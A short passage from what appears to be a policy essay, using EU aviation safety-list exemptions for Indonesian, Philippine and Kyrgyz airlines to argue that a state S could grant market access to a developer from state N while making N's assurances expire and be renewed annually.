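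Aviation gives mixed evidence on how serious this problem is. The EU exempted the first Indonesian airlines in 2009 but did not lift the national ban until 2018. It exempted the Philippine flag carrier in 2013 and cleared the country's remaining airlines two years later. Kyrgyzstan's airlines spent 20 years under a nationwide ban, so refusing exemptions doesn't guarantee quick reform either. The Commission says countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight, but it runs the list and has an interest in saying so.

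Three countries are too few to separate the effect of exemptions from differences in money, politics and the number of airlines. But they suggest that S shouldn't keep A out just because it hopes N will soon change its laws. S could instead make N's assurances expire every year, so that N's government had to keep dealing with S even after N's largest developer had entered the market. At each renewal, S could ask what N had done about B.
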